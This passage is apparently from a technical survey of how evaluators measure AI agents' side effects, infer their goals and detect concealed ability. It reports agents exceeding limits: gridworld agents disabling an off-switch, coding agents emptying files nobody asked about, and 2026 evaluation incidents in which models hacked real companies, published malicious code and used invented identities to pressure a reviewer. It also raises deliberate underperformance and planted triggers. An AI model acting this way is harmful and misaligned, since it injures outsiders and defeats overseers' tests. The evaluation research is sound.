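Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure changes in the ability to achieve goals instead of states. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total discounted reward available for auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

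Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent's reward R(s, a) becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The denominator stops the units of the auxiliary rewards from affecting the result, and λ sets how cautious the agent should be.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, restoring last year's accounts and storing a large new file. If the agent does nothing, their values are 6 and 4. If it deletes the backup, they become 0 and 5. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7, which is 0.7 after division by 10. With λ = 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, the agent loses 0.47 of reward.

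The improvement in the second goal adds to the penalty, because Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses. They penalise gains because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost anything. Counting gains could also be useful to an evaluator. If the disk agent gives itself administrator rights, it may not have put any state out of reach, so relative reachability could be 0, but its ability to achieve many goals has changed.

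### What an evaluator needs to know

Both measures were designed as penalties for training, but an outsider could calculate them after a run. Neither requires the agent's weights, because each formula takes a maximum over all possible policies. That maximum depends on what the available commands could still achieve from a given state, not on what this agent would do next.

To compute relative reachability, the evaluator needs to know the possible states, the available commands, the probability that each command leads from one state to another, and what happens when the agent does nothing. Attainable utility also requires a set of auxiliary goals, and the evaluator needs the same knowledge of the environment to work out their values. Turner and colleagues' agent instead learned the values by trial and error over 6,000 practice episodes, but that requires a simulator that can be reset thousands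 of times.

A real server has far too many states for this. A disk with only 100 files, each present or absent, has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) also objects that impact measures need observable states, which limits them to fairly simple environments. Errors in the model carry over to the score. For example, an evaluator who doesn't know about a copy of the backup in another building will report a permanent loss when there was none.

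The early experiments avoided these problems by using gridworlds, small worlds of squares where the designer knows every rule. Turner and colleagues used five of them with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. In one world, five random goals were enough for the agent to push a crate without jamming it in a corner. But the version of the agent that learned by trial and error disabled its off-switch, because the penalty covered only a single step and the benefit of disabling the switch came later.

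*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided larger, changing worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where a single action can set off a long chain of effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reported that one randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects on four SafeLife tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applied a penalty of the same form to language-model agents, replacing the Q-values with scores from other models. This removes the need to calculate what is achievable in the environment, but makes the penalty depend on what those other models detect.

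### Measuring side effects in practice

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents through tests. Evaluators look for particular changes and rarely calculate reachability.

The simplest way to detect side effects is to compare the system before and after the run. The evaluator records the files, their contents and permissions, and the running processes both times, then looks for differences that the task doesn't explain. This detects only changes to the things recorded, and it misses changes that the agent reverses before the run ends. If the agent gives everyone access to a private folder for ten minutes and then restores the original permissions, the two records match. A log of every change would include both changes to the permissions.

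A change can be harmless in one situation and serious in another. Deleting a backup, for example, is serious if the only other copy is already gone. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a test for agents that work in company software, includes sequences in which the last action looks harmless until one reconstructs the state of the system.

A control run shows what changes without the agent. The evaluator starts an identical server, leaves it alone for the same length of time, and takes the same snapshots. Logs will have grown, and the expired backup will be gone. If the environment is random, one control run isn't enough. Suppose the server's clean-up sometimes malfunctions and deletes an unexpired backup. If that backup disappears in 30 of 100 runs with the agent and 10 of 100 without it, the agent raised the rate by 20 percentage points, give or take 11. For any one lost backup, the evaluator may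 be able to tell from the log that the agent deleted it, but not whether the server would have deleted it anyway.

The comparison is cleaner if both runs start from the same saved state. *Software World Models* (2026) restores a saved state and executes several alternative changes from it to train a model that predicts the consequences of software changes. An evaluator could similarly restore two copies of the server to the moment before a suspicious command, run the command in only one, and compare the results.

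Evaluators can also plant objects that the agent has no reason to touch, such as a second backup or another team's folder. Changes to these objects are easy to detect and hard to justify as part of the task. However, an agent that leaves them alone may still change other objects, and it may be more careful than usual if it recognises the planted ones as part of a test.

Some effects appear only later, when a scheduled job runs or a colleague acts on an email, so the evaluator should check again after a few days. The control server has to keep running until then, because more changes unrelated to the agent will occur during a longer wait.

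### Tests that count unrequested changes

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the designers specified which changes the user has authorised. A program collects the changes the agent made, replays them on the original data to see whether they achieve the goal, and flags any that the user did not authorise. If the user asks for a reply to a customer and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket, the program finds that the agent achieved the goal but flags the comment as unauthorised.

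Nothing in this simulated office changes unless the agent changes it, so the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same. The list of authorised changes stands in for what a competent agent would have done. Comparing the agent's changes with this list shows whether it stayed within its instructions, but an unauthorised change may be harmless.

Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, attempted each task once. They achieved the goal in 89.2% of the 2,211 runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. Of the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included unauthorised changes.

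That last figure includes 45 tasks in which the request is ambiguous. For example, the user asks the agent to forward an email, and two emails fit the description. The agent is supposed to ask what the user meant, so any change counts as unauthorised, and the models made one in 38.8% of these runs. These tasks have no goal conditions, so every run automatically counts as a success. They account for about 190 of the roughly 250 "successful" runs with unauthorised changes. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included unauthorised changes.

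Models differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both achieved the goal about 88% of the time, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. In a smaller experiment with three models, a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52–71%, but it also lowered the rate of achieving the goal by 13–17 percentage points.

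People don't always agree on what a user has authorised. Three outside reviewers checked a sample of changes and reached a clear majority on 78 of them, but not on some others. The majority agreed with the program on 72 of those 78.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 150 coding tasks and found much higher rates. Each task has two programs that the agent doesn't see, one that checks the result and another that checks for one specific kind of damage. In one task, the agent has to write a script that appends one file to another, and running the script twice must not add the same text twice. Some agents satisfy this by emptying the source file after copying it, which nobody asked for.

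| Model | Completed the task | Completed it without the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 44.7% |

Every task in the test had already led an agent to cause damage, so the result does not mean that agents cause damage in more than half of ordinary coding tasks. To build the test, Chen and colleagues had a language model make small changes to ordinary tasks until an agent completed one and caused damage. They used two models for this, collected 1,046 such cases, and kept the 150 that the same two models rated highest. The result shows that stronger models often cause damage on tasks found with weaker ones.

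Given up to five attempts per task, the search found a damaging version for 64% or 71% of task-agent combinations, depending on which model proposed the changes. Damaging versions are therefore easy to find, but how often users would write one by accident is unknown.

People reviewed 25 of the 150 tasks and judged 21 valid, so some of the reported damage may not be real. But the checks cover only one kind of damage per task and only the final state, so they miss anything else the agent did and anything it reversed.

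How often an agent causes a side effect also depends on what it must give up to avoid it. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures this by showing a model an animal and the price of not killing it. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. The disk agent might spare the backup when the temporary files are in one folder but delete it when they are spread over a thousand, so testing the agent on tidy servers would be weak evidence of how it behaves on untidy ones.

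### Effects outside the test environment

All these tests assume that the agent can affect only what the evaluator is watching. In the summer of 2026, two organisations reported tests in which this assumption was false.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs of its security tests. Anthropic did the review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In six of the runs Anthropic reviewed, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations. The earliest incident dated from April.

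The models' task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told them that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, they did. The models also ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses for its public products. The consequences varied:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 reached one company's systems, including a database with several hundred rows of real data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real.
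- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It had talked itself into believing that it was still in a simulation.
- In one run, an unreleased model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Comparing the test network before and after these runs could not have revealed the damage, because it was on other people's computers. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. The evidence was in the transcripts, but nobody had looked for it there. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but nobody can apply this rate elsewhere, because the runs covered many different tests and models.

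The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience between 25 and 28 July. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14%).

AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents not to involve outsiders. The public cannot use the models in this configuration, and AISI does not know how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

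The rate also differed greatly between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

The runs were also not independent. The interval is calculated as if they were, so it understates the true uncertainty. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5. One agent left accounts and materials on a public website, where later agents found and used them. AISI could restart its own machines between runs but could not undo changes to the internet, so the side effects of one run became part of the starting state of the next.

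In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. AISI discovered the incident because its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself. On the day of AISI's disclosure, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent testing firm had found new cases.

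AISI now plans to limit internet access more tightly and to monitor each run as it happens, and Anthropic concludes that evaluators should check every possible route to the internet before a test begins. These measures protect outsiders and make side effects easier to measure, because an evaluator can take a complete snapshot of a closed system. However, the designers of a closed system have to decide in advance how outsiders would react. In a simulated software project, nobody will reject the malicious code unless the designers have included a suspicious reviewer.

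## Inferring goals and beliefs, and predicting behaviour in new environments

No test environment contains everything that an agent will meet in use. Evaluators therefore try to infer an agent's goals and beliefs, and use them to predict what it will do elsewhere. If the disk agent spares backups in tests because it values them, it will probably spare them on a new kind of server too, but it may not if it spares them only because the temporary files were easier to find.

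### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. It represents the goals as a reward function, which assigns each step a number based on the state, the action and the next state. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ for some discount factor γ below 1. The evaluator, who knows how the environment responds to each action, watches the agent and looks for a reward function under which the agent's policy is optimal.

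A reward of zero at every step makes all policies equally good, so it makes any observed policy optimal but reveals nothing about the agent's goals. Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for inferring reward functions in 2000. These looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the others by the widest margin (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*). This gives a single answer, but it may not be the true reward function.

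Potential-based shaping, which Ng and others studied in 1999, is a less obvious way to change a reward function without changing the best behaviour. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for a step from s to s′ as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9, and the potential is 20 whenever the backup is gone and 0 whenever it exists. The new function adds 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 points for deleting the backup. It also takes away 2 points on every later step, because 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2. Discounted back to the moment of deletion, these losses add up to

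2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 18,

which cancels the gain exactly. If somebody restores the backup, the agent loses 20 points at that moment, and the total is again zero. The two reward functions therefore have the same optimal policies. But an evaluator who recovered the second one, and noticed only the 18 points, would conclude that the agent wants to destroy backups.

### When the ambiguity matters

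An evaluator doesn't always need the exact reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test of whether an ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be what the evaluator would observe, given unlimited data, if the true reward function were R. Let g(R) be what he wants to know. The ambiguity is harmless if

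f(R₁) = f(R₂) ⇒ g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions.

For example, let f(R) be the optimal policy on the test server. If the evaluator wants to predict the optimal policy on another server, potential-based shaping is harmless, because it preserves optimal policies in every environment with the same discount. But it can mislead him if he wants to predict how the agent would act with a more short-sighted discount. With γ = 0.5, the losses after deleting the backup add up to only 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 2, so deletion would bring a net gain of 16 points under R₂ and no such gain under R₁.

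Another ambiguity directly affects predictions about other servers. Skalse and colleagues define a transformation that moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Suppose the disk agent's command to stop the database works 80% of the time. A reward of 10 when it works and 0 when it fails has an expected value of 8, and so does a reward of 8 in both cases. Observing optimal behaviour on this server therefore cannot reveal which reward function the agent has. On a server where the command works half the time, the expected values are 5 and 8. If the agent could do something else worth 6 points, it would send the command only under the second reward function.

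The same transformation can change the reward for impossible steps by any amount. If the test server doesn't let the agent delete backups, any reward for deleting them fits the agent's behaviour there. A clean record on that server is therefore no evidence of what the agent would do with administrator rights.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that further analysis of the same data can't remove an ambiguity, because anything computed from the data inherits it. Other experiments can remove it, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh that observing an agent's optimal policies under all possible environment dynamics resolves all of the ambiguity except the scale and zero point of the rewards, which don't affect the agent's preferences. For the database command, a first step would be to test the agent on a second, less reliable server.

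Evaluators can also learn from an agent's mistakes. A common assumption is that the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βA), where A measures how good the action is compared with the alternatives, and β measures how consistently the agent prefers better actions. If it chooses temporary files over the backup nine times out of ten, the difference in value is ln(9)/β, which is about 2.2 if β is 1 and about 1.1 if β is 2. The evaluator therefore needs to know β to learn how strong the preference is.

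This method assumes that mistakes are random, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it gives wrong results when an agent repeats the same kind of mistake. If the disk agent always skips slow folders because it wrongly believes that it is short of time, the method will infer that the agent prefers to leave the files in those folders where they are.

### Separating goals from planning

The methods so far assume that the agent is optimal or departs from optimality in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer without such an assumption. They were interested in machines that learn what people want, but their argument applies to any agent. They define a planner as a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skills and biases. A planner p and a reward function R explain a policy π if p(R) = π.

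"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that every reward function can explain every policy, given a suitable planner (the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy). The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Observing more runs would not help to identify the reward function, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

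The paper gives three extreme explanations that work for any policy. Applied to the disk agent, they are:

- The agent has no goals at all and follows a fixed list of rules.
- The agent gets a point whenever it does what it in fact does, and always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent loses a point whenever it does what it in fact does, and always chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward.

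Choosing the simplest explanation probably won't lead us to the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation contains enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The three explanations above consist of the policy and a few extra lines, so they are close to the minimum complexity. A realistic explanation, which lists what the agent wants and its biases, is likely to be longer.

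Simplicity doesn't reveal the direction of the agent's goals either. We can reverse any explanation by changing the sign of every reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives, which adds only a line or two to the program. "It wants to keep backups and is fairly good at it" is therefore about as simple as "It wants to destroy backups and reliably does the opposite of what it wants."

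The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the first theorem. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so one could design a language that makes the realistic explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this won't happen in a reasonable language, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what "reasonable" means.

All these explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the agent stays the same, but their predictions differ once its planner changes. Suppose a developer gives the disk agent a better planner and leaves its goals alone. An agent that wanted to keep backups will now protect them more reliably, while one that wanted to destroy them, and had been protecting them by mistake, will start deleting them. The explanations also imply different ways to help the agent get what it wants. Whatever a helper does, some reward function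 fits the observed behaviour and makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the agent's goals or its rationality that observation cannot provide. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on who is being irrational. An evaluator might assume that an AI agent is good at its task and wants roughly what its training rewarded.

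### Predicting a competent agent

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what follows from assumptions of this kind. The evaluator knows the agent's utility Y, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well things turn out. The agent chooses whatever maximises the expected value of Y according to its internal causal model, a set of rules that determine each variable from other variables and from hidden chance factors. The agent can use this model to predict what would happen if somebody set a variable to a particular value. It doesn't have to literally contain such a model, as long as it behaves as if it did.

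An agent is grounded in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every possible decision there. The evaluator wants to predict what the agent will do after the environment changes. The agent is weakly predictable if the evaluator can rule out at least one decision because it isn't optimal in any model that fits the data, and strongly predictable if the evaluator can rule out all but one this way. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two possible decisions.

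In the paper's main example, a medical agent chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and Z, which is also 0 or 1, stands for the patient's blood pressure. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient is. The agent is grounded, so it knows how often each treatment succeeds at each level of blood pressure. Now some patients start taking a second drug, which sets Z to 1. The table shows the results for each type in two different models:

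| Type | Z without the drug | Y without the drug: treatment 0, 1 | Y with the drug, model A: treatment 0, 1 | Y with the drug, model B: treatment 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Success rate | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

Without the drug, the models make identical predictions. With it, an agent using model A will choose treatment 1, and an agent using model B will choose treatment 0. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at the new level. They can differ on the other three types because nobody has seen those patients with Z = 1. Shaw and colleagues' two hidden processes also produced identical data, but the difference between them never affected anything observable, while the difference between models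 A and B changes the agent's decision.

### How large the gap can be

The preference gap is the expected utility of one decision minus that of another, according to the agent's model. To find its lowest possible value, we assume the worst about the first decision and the best about the second wherever there are no data.

Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients. Treatment 1 works for both, which contributes 0.4 to its success rate, and treatment 0 works only for type 4, which contributes 0.2. The other 60% are unknown. If treatment 1 fails for all of them and treatment 0 always works, the gap in favour of treatment 1 is

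0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4.

If instead treatment 0 always fails for them and treatment 1 always works, the gap in favour of treatment 0 is

0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8.

Both lower bounds are negative, so the evaluator can't rule out either treatment. The data are still of some use, because without them each bound would be −1.

Theorem 1 in Bellot and colleagues extends this calculation to agents that observe something about each case, the context c, before they decide. Suppose that the change sets Z to the value z. For each decision d, let s(d) be the share of earlier cases with both context c and Z = z, let y(d) be the average utility in those cases, and let u(d) be the share of earlier cases in which Z had some other value. The evaluator can rule out decision d\* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

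y(d)s(d) / (s(d) + u(d)) − (y(d\*)s(d\*) + u(d\*)) / (s(d\*) + u(d\*)) > 0.

To predict the agent strongly, he needs to find a decision d that satisfies the condition for every alternative d\*.

The condition is hard to satisfy in rare contexts. Suppose that 90% of patients already have Z = 1, and that the agent can see whether a patient is dizzy. In 5% of cases, the patient has Z = 1 and is dizzy, and for these patients treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 never does. The left-hand side is then

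0.05/0.15 − 0.10/0.15 ≈ −0.33,

so the evaluator still can't rule out treatment 0. As far as he knows, the agent may believe that the drug will make the other 10% of patients dizzy too, and that these patients respond in the opposite way. If dizzy patients with Z = 1 made up 20% of cases instead of 5%, the result would be +0.33, and he could predict that the agent will choose treatment 1.

These quantities describe what the treatments do and don't depend on how often the agent chose each one, so an evaluator could get them from a clinical trial without watching the agent. The prediction about the agent comes from assuming that it knows these facts and acts on them. An agent with a planted trigger would violate that assumption, because it stops maximising Y when the trigger appears.

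The theorem also needs data on the results of every decision. If a finished agent always gives treatment 1, its record contains nothing about treatment 0, and the evaluator can't do the calculation. Bellot and colleagues suggest that the data might come from a period in which the agent explored before settling on a policy. The evaluator could instead use data from elsewhere, but would then have to assume that the agent knows the effects of a treatment it never gives.

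### Weaker assumptions

Bellot and colleagues also consider agents that don't fit the ideal, and changes that the evaluator can't describe exactly. Their lower bounds for the medical example are:

| Situation | Gap in favour of treatment 1 | Gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded agent, the drug sets Z to 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The agent's probabilities are slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
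| The agent maximises something close to Y | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older patients, 90% of whom have Z = 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Z changes in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the agent's probabilities can differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues found these bounds by trying random probabilities within that limit, which tends to miss the most extreme ones. Lowering each relevant probability by the full 0.1, where possible, gives −0.6 and −0.9.

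In the third row, the agent has learned its own idea of a healthy patient, and at least 90% of patients with Y = 1 fit that idea. If the evaluator knows nothing about the relationship between Y and what the agent maximises, both bounds are −1. He is then in much the same position as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who can't infer anything about an agent's goals without making assumptions about them.

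In the fourth row, the agent instead moves to a hospital where more patients have Z = 1 for unknown reasons, and the bounds apply to those patients. Data on how common Z = 1 is in the new hospital help with one of the two bounds. In the last row, nothing is known about the change, so no data from the original environment can rule out any decision.

An agent may also fail to notice small differences in expected utility. If it reliably rejects a decision only when another is better by more than some amount λ, the left-hand side of the condition must be greater than λ instead of 0.

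An agent that is grounded in several environments has fewer possible models, so the evaluator can use whichever combination of environments gives the tightest bounds. Causal knowledge can also tighten the bounds, for example knowing that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery after accounting for a third variable.

### Perceived fairness and harm

An agent's model also determines whether the agent regards its own decisions as fair or harmful. Under the definition that Bellot and colleagues use, an agent regards its choice of treatment for a patient as fair if, according to its model, the same treatment would have had the same expected utility had the patient belonged to another group.

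Behaviour can't show whether the agent means to be fair. If a treatment succeeds for 70% of patients in the first group, the agent may believe that belonging to the other group would have changed their success rate by anything from −70 to +30 percentage points. This range always includes zero, so an evaluator can never prove that the agent means to be unfair. But the range is also always 100 points wide, so the evaluator can't show that the agent is close to fair either.

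Harm is easier to infer, because the evaluator can narrow the harm that the agent perceives to a range. A decision harms a patient if he would have done better under some default decision. A grounded agent knows how often both decisions succeed, which limits how many patients it can believe it has harmed. For instance, an agent that knows its treatment almost always works can't believe that the treatment harms many people.

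### Extracting a model of the environment

So far, the evaluator has set neither the agent's goal nor the situation it faces after the change. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an evaluator who can choose the agent's goals can learn far more.

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the environment's rules never change. The agent is deterministic and receives a goal, which is either a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent is competent if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

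The proof turns the agent's choices into bets. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often the disk agent's command to stop the database works. The true figure is 80%, and the database can be started again after each attempt. He proceeds as follows:

1. Choose two different actions, A and B, to serve as signals.
2. Offer the agent a choice of two goals. It can begin with A and then have the command work at most k times in ten attempts, or begin with B and then have the command work more than k times.
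3. Record the agent's first action, then reset the agent and repeat with a higher k.
4. Find the first k at which the agent begins with A.

The agent can't affect whether the command works, so it can only choose the likelier goal. For k = 7, the first goal succeeds 32% of the time and the second 68%, so a competent agent begins with B. For k = 8, the figures are 62% and 38%, so it begins with A. The agent switches when k reaches the median number of successes, which is 8 here. The evaluator subtracts ½ from this number and divides by the number of attempts to get an estimate of 7.5/10 = 75%. With a hundred attempts instead of ten, the agent would switch at k = 80 and the estimate would be 79.5%.

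The agent doesn't have to be optimal. With ten attempts, choosing the less likely goal leads to success only 48% as often as choosing the likelier one at k = 7, and 60% as often at k = 8. An agent that always achieves at least 70% of the best possible success rate therefore has to choose the likelier goal in both cases.

The evaluator can do the same for every state, action and result, and so build a complete model of the environment without looking inside the agent. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error of the estimate is at most

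√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A bet on 100 attempts has a depth of 201, because each attempt involves two subgoals and the signal adds one. For P = 0.8 and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.04. This limit equals the standard error from sending the command 100 times and counting the successes. It rises to 0.057 for an agent that achieves half the best possible success rate, and to about 0.13 for one that achieves a tenth.

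Rare events are harder to infer from an agent's bets. If the command corrupts the database 1% of the time, "never" is the more likely result for any number of attempts up to 68. An agent that can't handle sequences longer than that doesn't need to know that the danger exists, and its bets won't reveal it. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not reveal anything about the probabilities, even if it is optimal. For example, if all actions have the same effects, any choice is optimal, so the agent doesn't need to know the probabilities.

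### Testing the extraction method

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained each agent on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, and repeated the training ten times for each amount of experience. Some of the average errors in the recovered probabilities were:

| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
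|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Going beyond depth 50 made little difference, probably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that did well on average.

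However, Richens and colleagues built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover such a model from an agent's choices alone, but not how well it would work on a language-model agent, which might do badly on long bets even if it knew the relevant facts.

The competence assumption is also hard to check from outside. To measure δ, the evaluator needs the best possible success rate for each goal, which he can't calculate without the probabilities he is trying to find. If an agent is wrong about the environment but bets consistently, he would recover its mistaken beliefs instead. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers an agent's own model, within the same error, if the agent is competent according to that model. Without an independent check, the evaluator may not know whether he has learned about the environment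 or about the agent's beliefs.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the assumptions. In the first extension, the agent may choose its actions at random. The evaluator looks for the value of k at which the agent becomes more likely to choose A than B as its first action. In practice, the evaluator would have to repeat each query to estimate these probabilities.

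This works only if δ is less than ½. An agent that always flipped a coin between the two goals would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. Below that limit, for m attempts, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

With P = 0.8, 100 attempts and δ = 0.2, this comes to 0.073, compared with 0.045 for a deterministic agent.

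The second extension covers agents that can't see the full state of the environment. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes admits that this seems counterintuitive, but explains that the agent only has to choose the right bet at the start. After that, it can act at random, because it will eventually reach the right state and try the action often enough to achieve the goal, possibly without noticing.

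The result depends on the goals referring to the true states, including differences that the agent can't see, and having no time limit. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that can't tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. A time limit might also invalidate the proof, because wandering at random would no longer be good enough.

Cifuentes also simplifies the bets for deterministic agents. The original goals combine a huge number of possible sequences of successes and failures, whereas each new goal offers only two. An optimal disk agent would rather bet on seven successes in a row (21%) than on one failure (20%), but would rather bet on one failure than on eight successes in a row (17%). From these two choices, the evaluator can calculate that the command works between 79.7% and 81.2% of the time. But the first choice is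 so close that an agent that fell 5% short of the best possible success rate could choose either bet. For imperfect agents, the evaluator therefore has to use longer sequences and accept a wider range for the estimate.

### Why the results do not conflict

An evaluator can extract an accurate model of the environment from a competent agent, yet may be unable to predict what the same agent will do when the environment changes. These results are compatible because they start from different information and answer different questions:

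| Result | What the evaluator knows or assumes | What he can vary | What he learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The environment, and how the agent plans | Nothing, or the environment | The agent's goals, with some ambiguity |
| Bellot and colleagues | The agent's utility, its competence, and the results of every decision so far | Nothing after the change | Which decisions the agent might make after the change |
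| Richens and colleagues | The agent's competence at many goals | The agent's goal | How the present environment works |

If we used the extraction method on the medical agent before the second drug was introduced, we would learn how often each treatment succeeds at each level of blood pressure. But the evaluator already had these figures, and they are the same in models A and B. The models differ in what happens when the drug sets Z to 1, which isn't among the transitions in the original environment.

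Richens and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Suppose two variables change together in each step. To achieve goals in the present environment, an agent needs to know how likely each combination of values is, but not which variable causes the other. It needs to know the causal direction too if it has to cope with changes to the environment. For example, a drug that changes blood pressure will also change recovery if blood pressure affects recovery, but not if recovery affects blood pressure. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough different changes must have learned a causal model.

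The evaluator could still get an answer by changing the test, but only if he thinks of the second drug before it appears. He could make giving the drug one of the agent's possible actions. The drug's effects would then be part of the environment, and the agent's bets about them would show which treatment it expects to work. He could also simulate patients who take the drug and watch what the agent does.

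Extraction also doesn't reveal the agent's own goals, because the evaluator supplies the goals and the theorem assumes the agent pursues them. The evaluator might learn from the disk agent's bets that it knows the backup is the only copy of last year's accounts. But he would still have to give it a full disk and an ordinary instruction to find out whether it deletes the backup anyway.

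## Failed tests, concealed ability and what internal access adds

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the disk agent could switch off the server's monitoring software. He tells it to do so in fifty runs, and it fails every time. The agent may be unable to do it, it may need a better prompt, another tool or more time, or it may have chosen to fail. The fifty failures are consistent with all three explanations, though one genuine success would have shown that the agent could do it.

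### How much a failure shows

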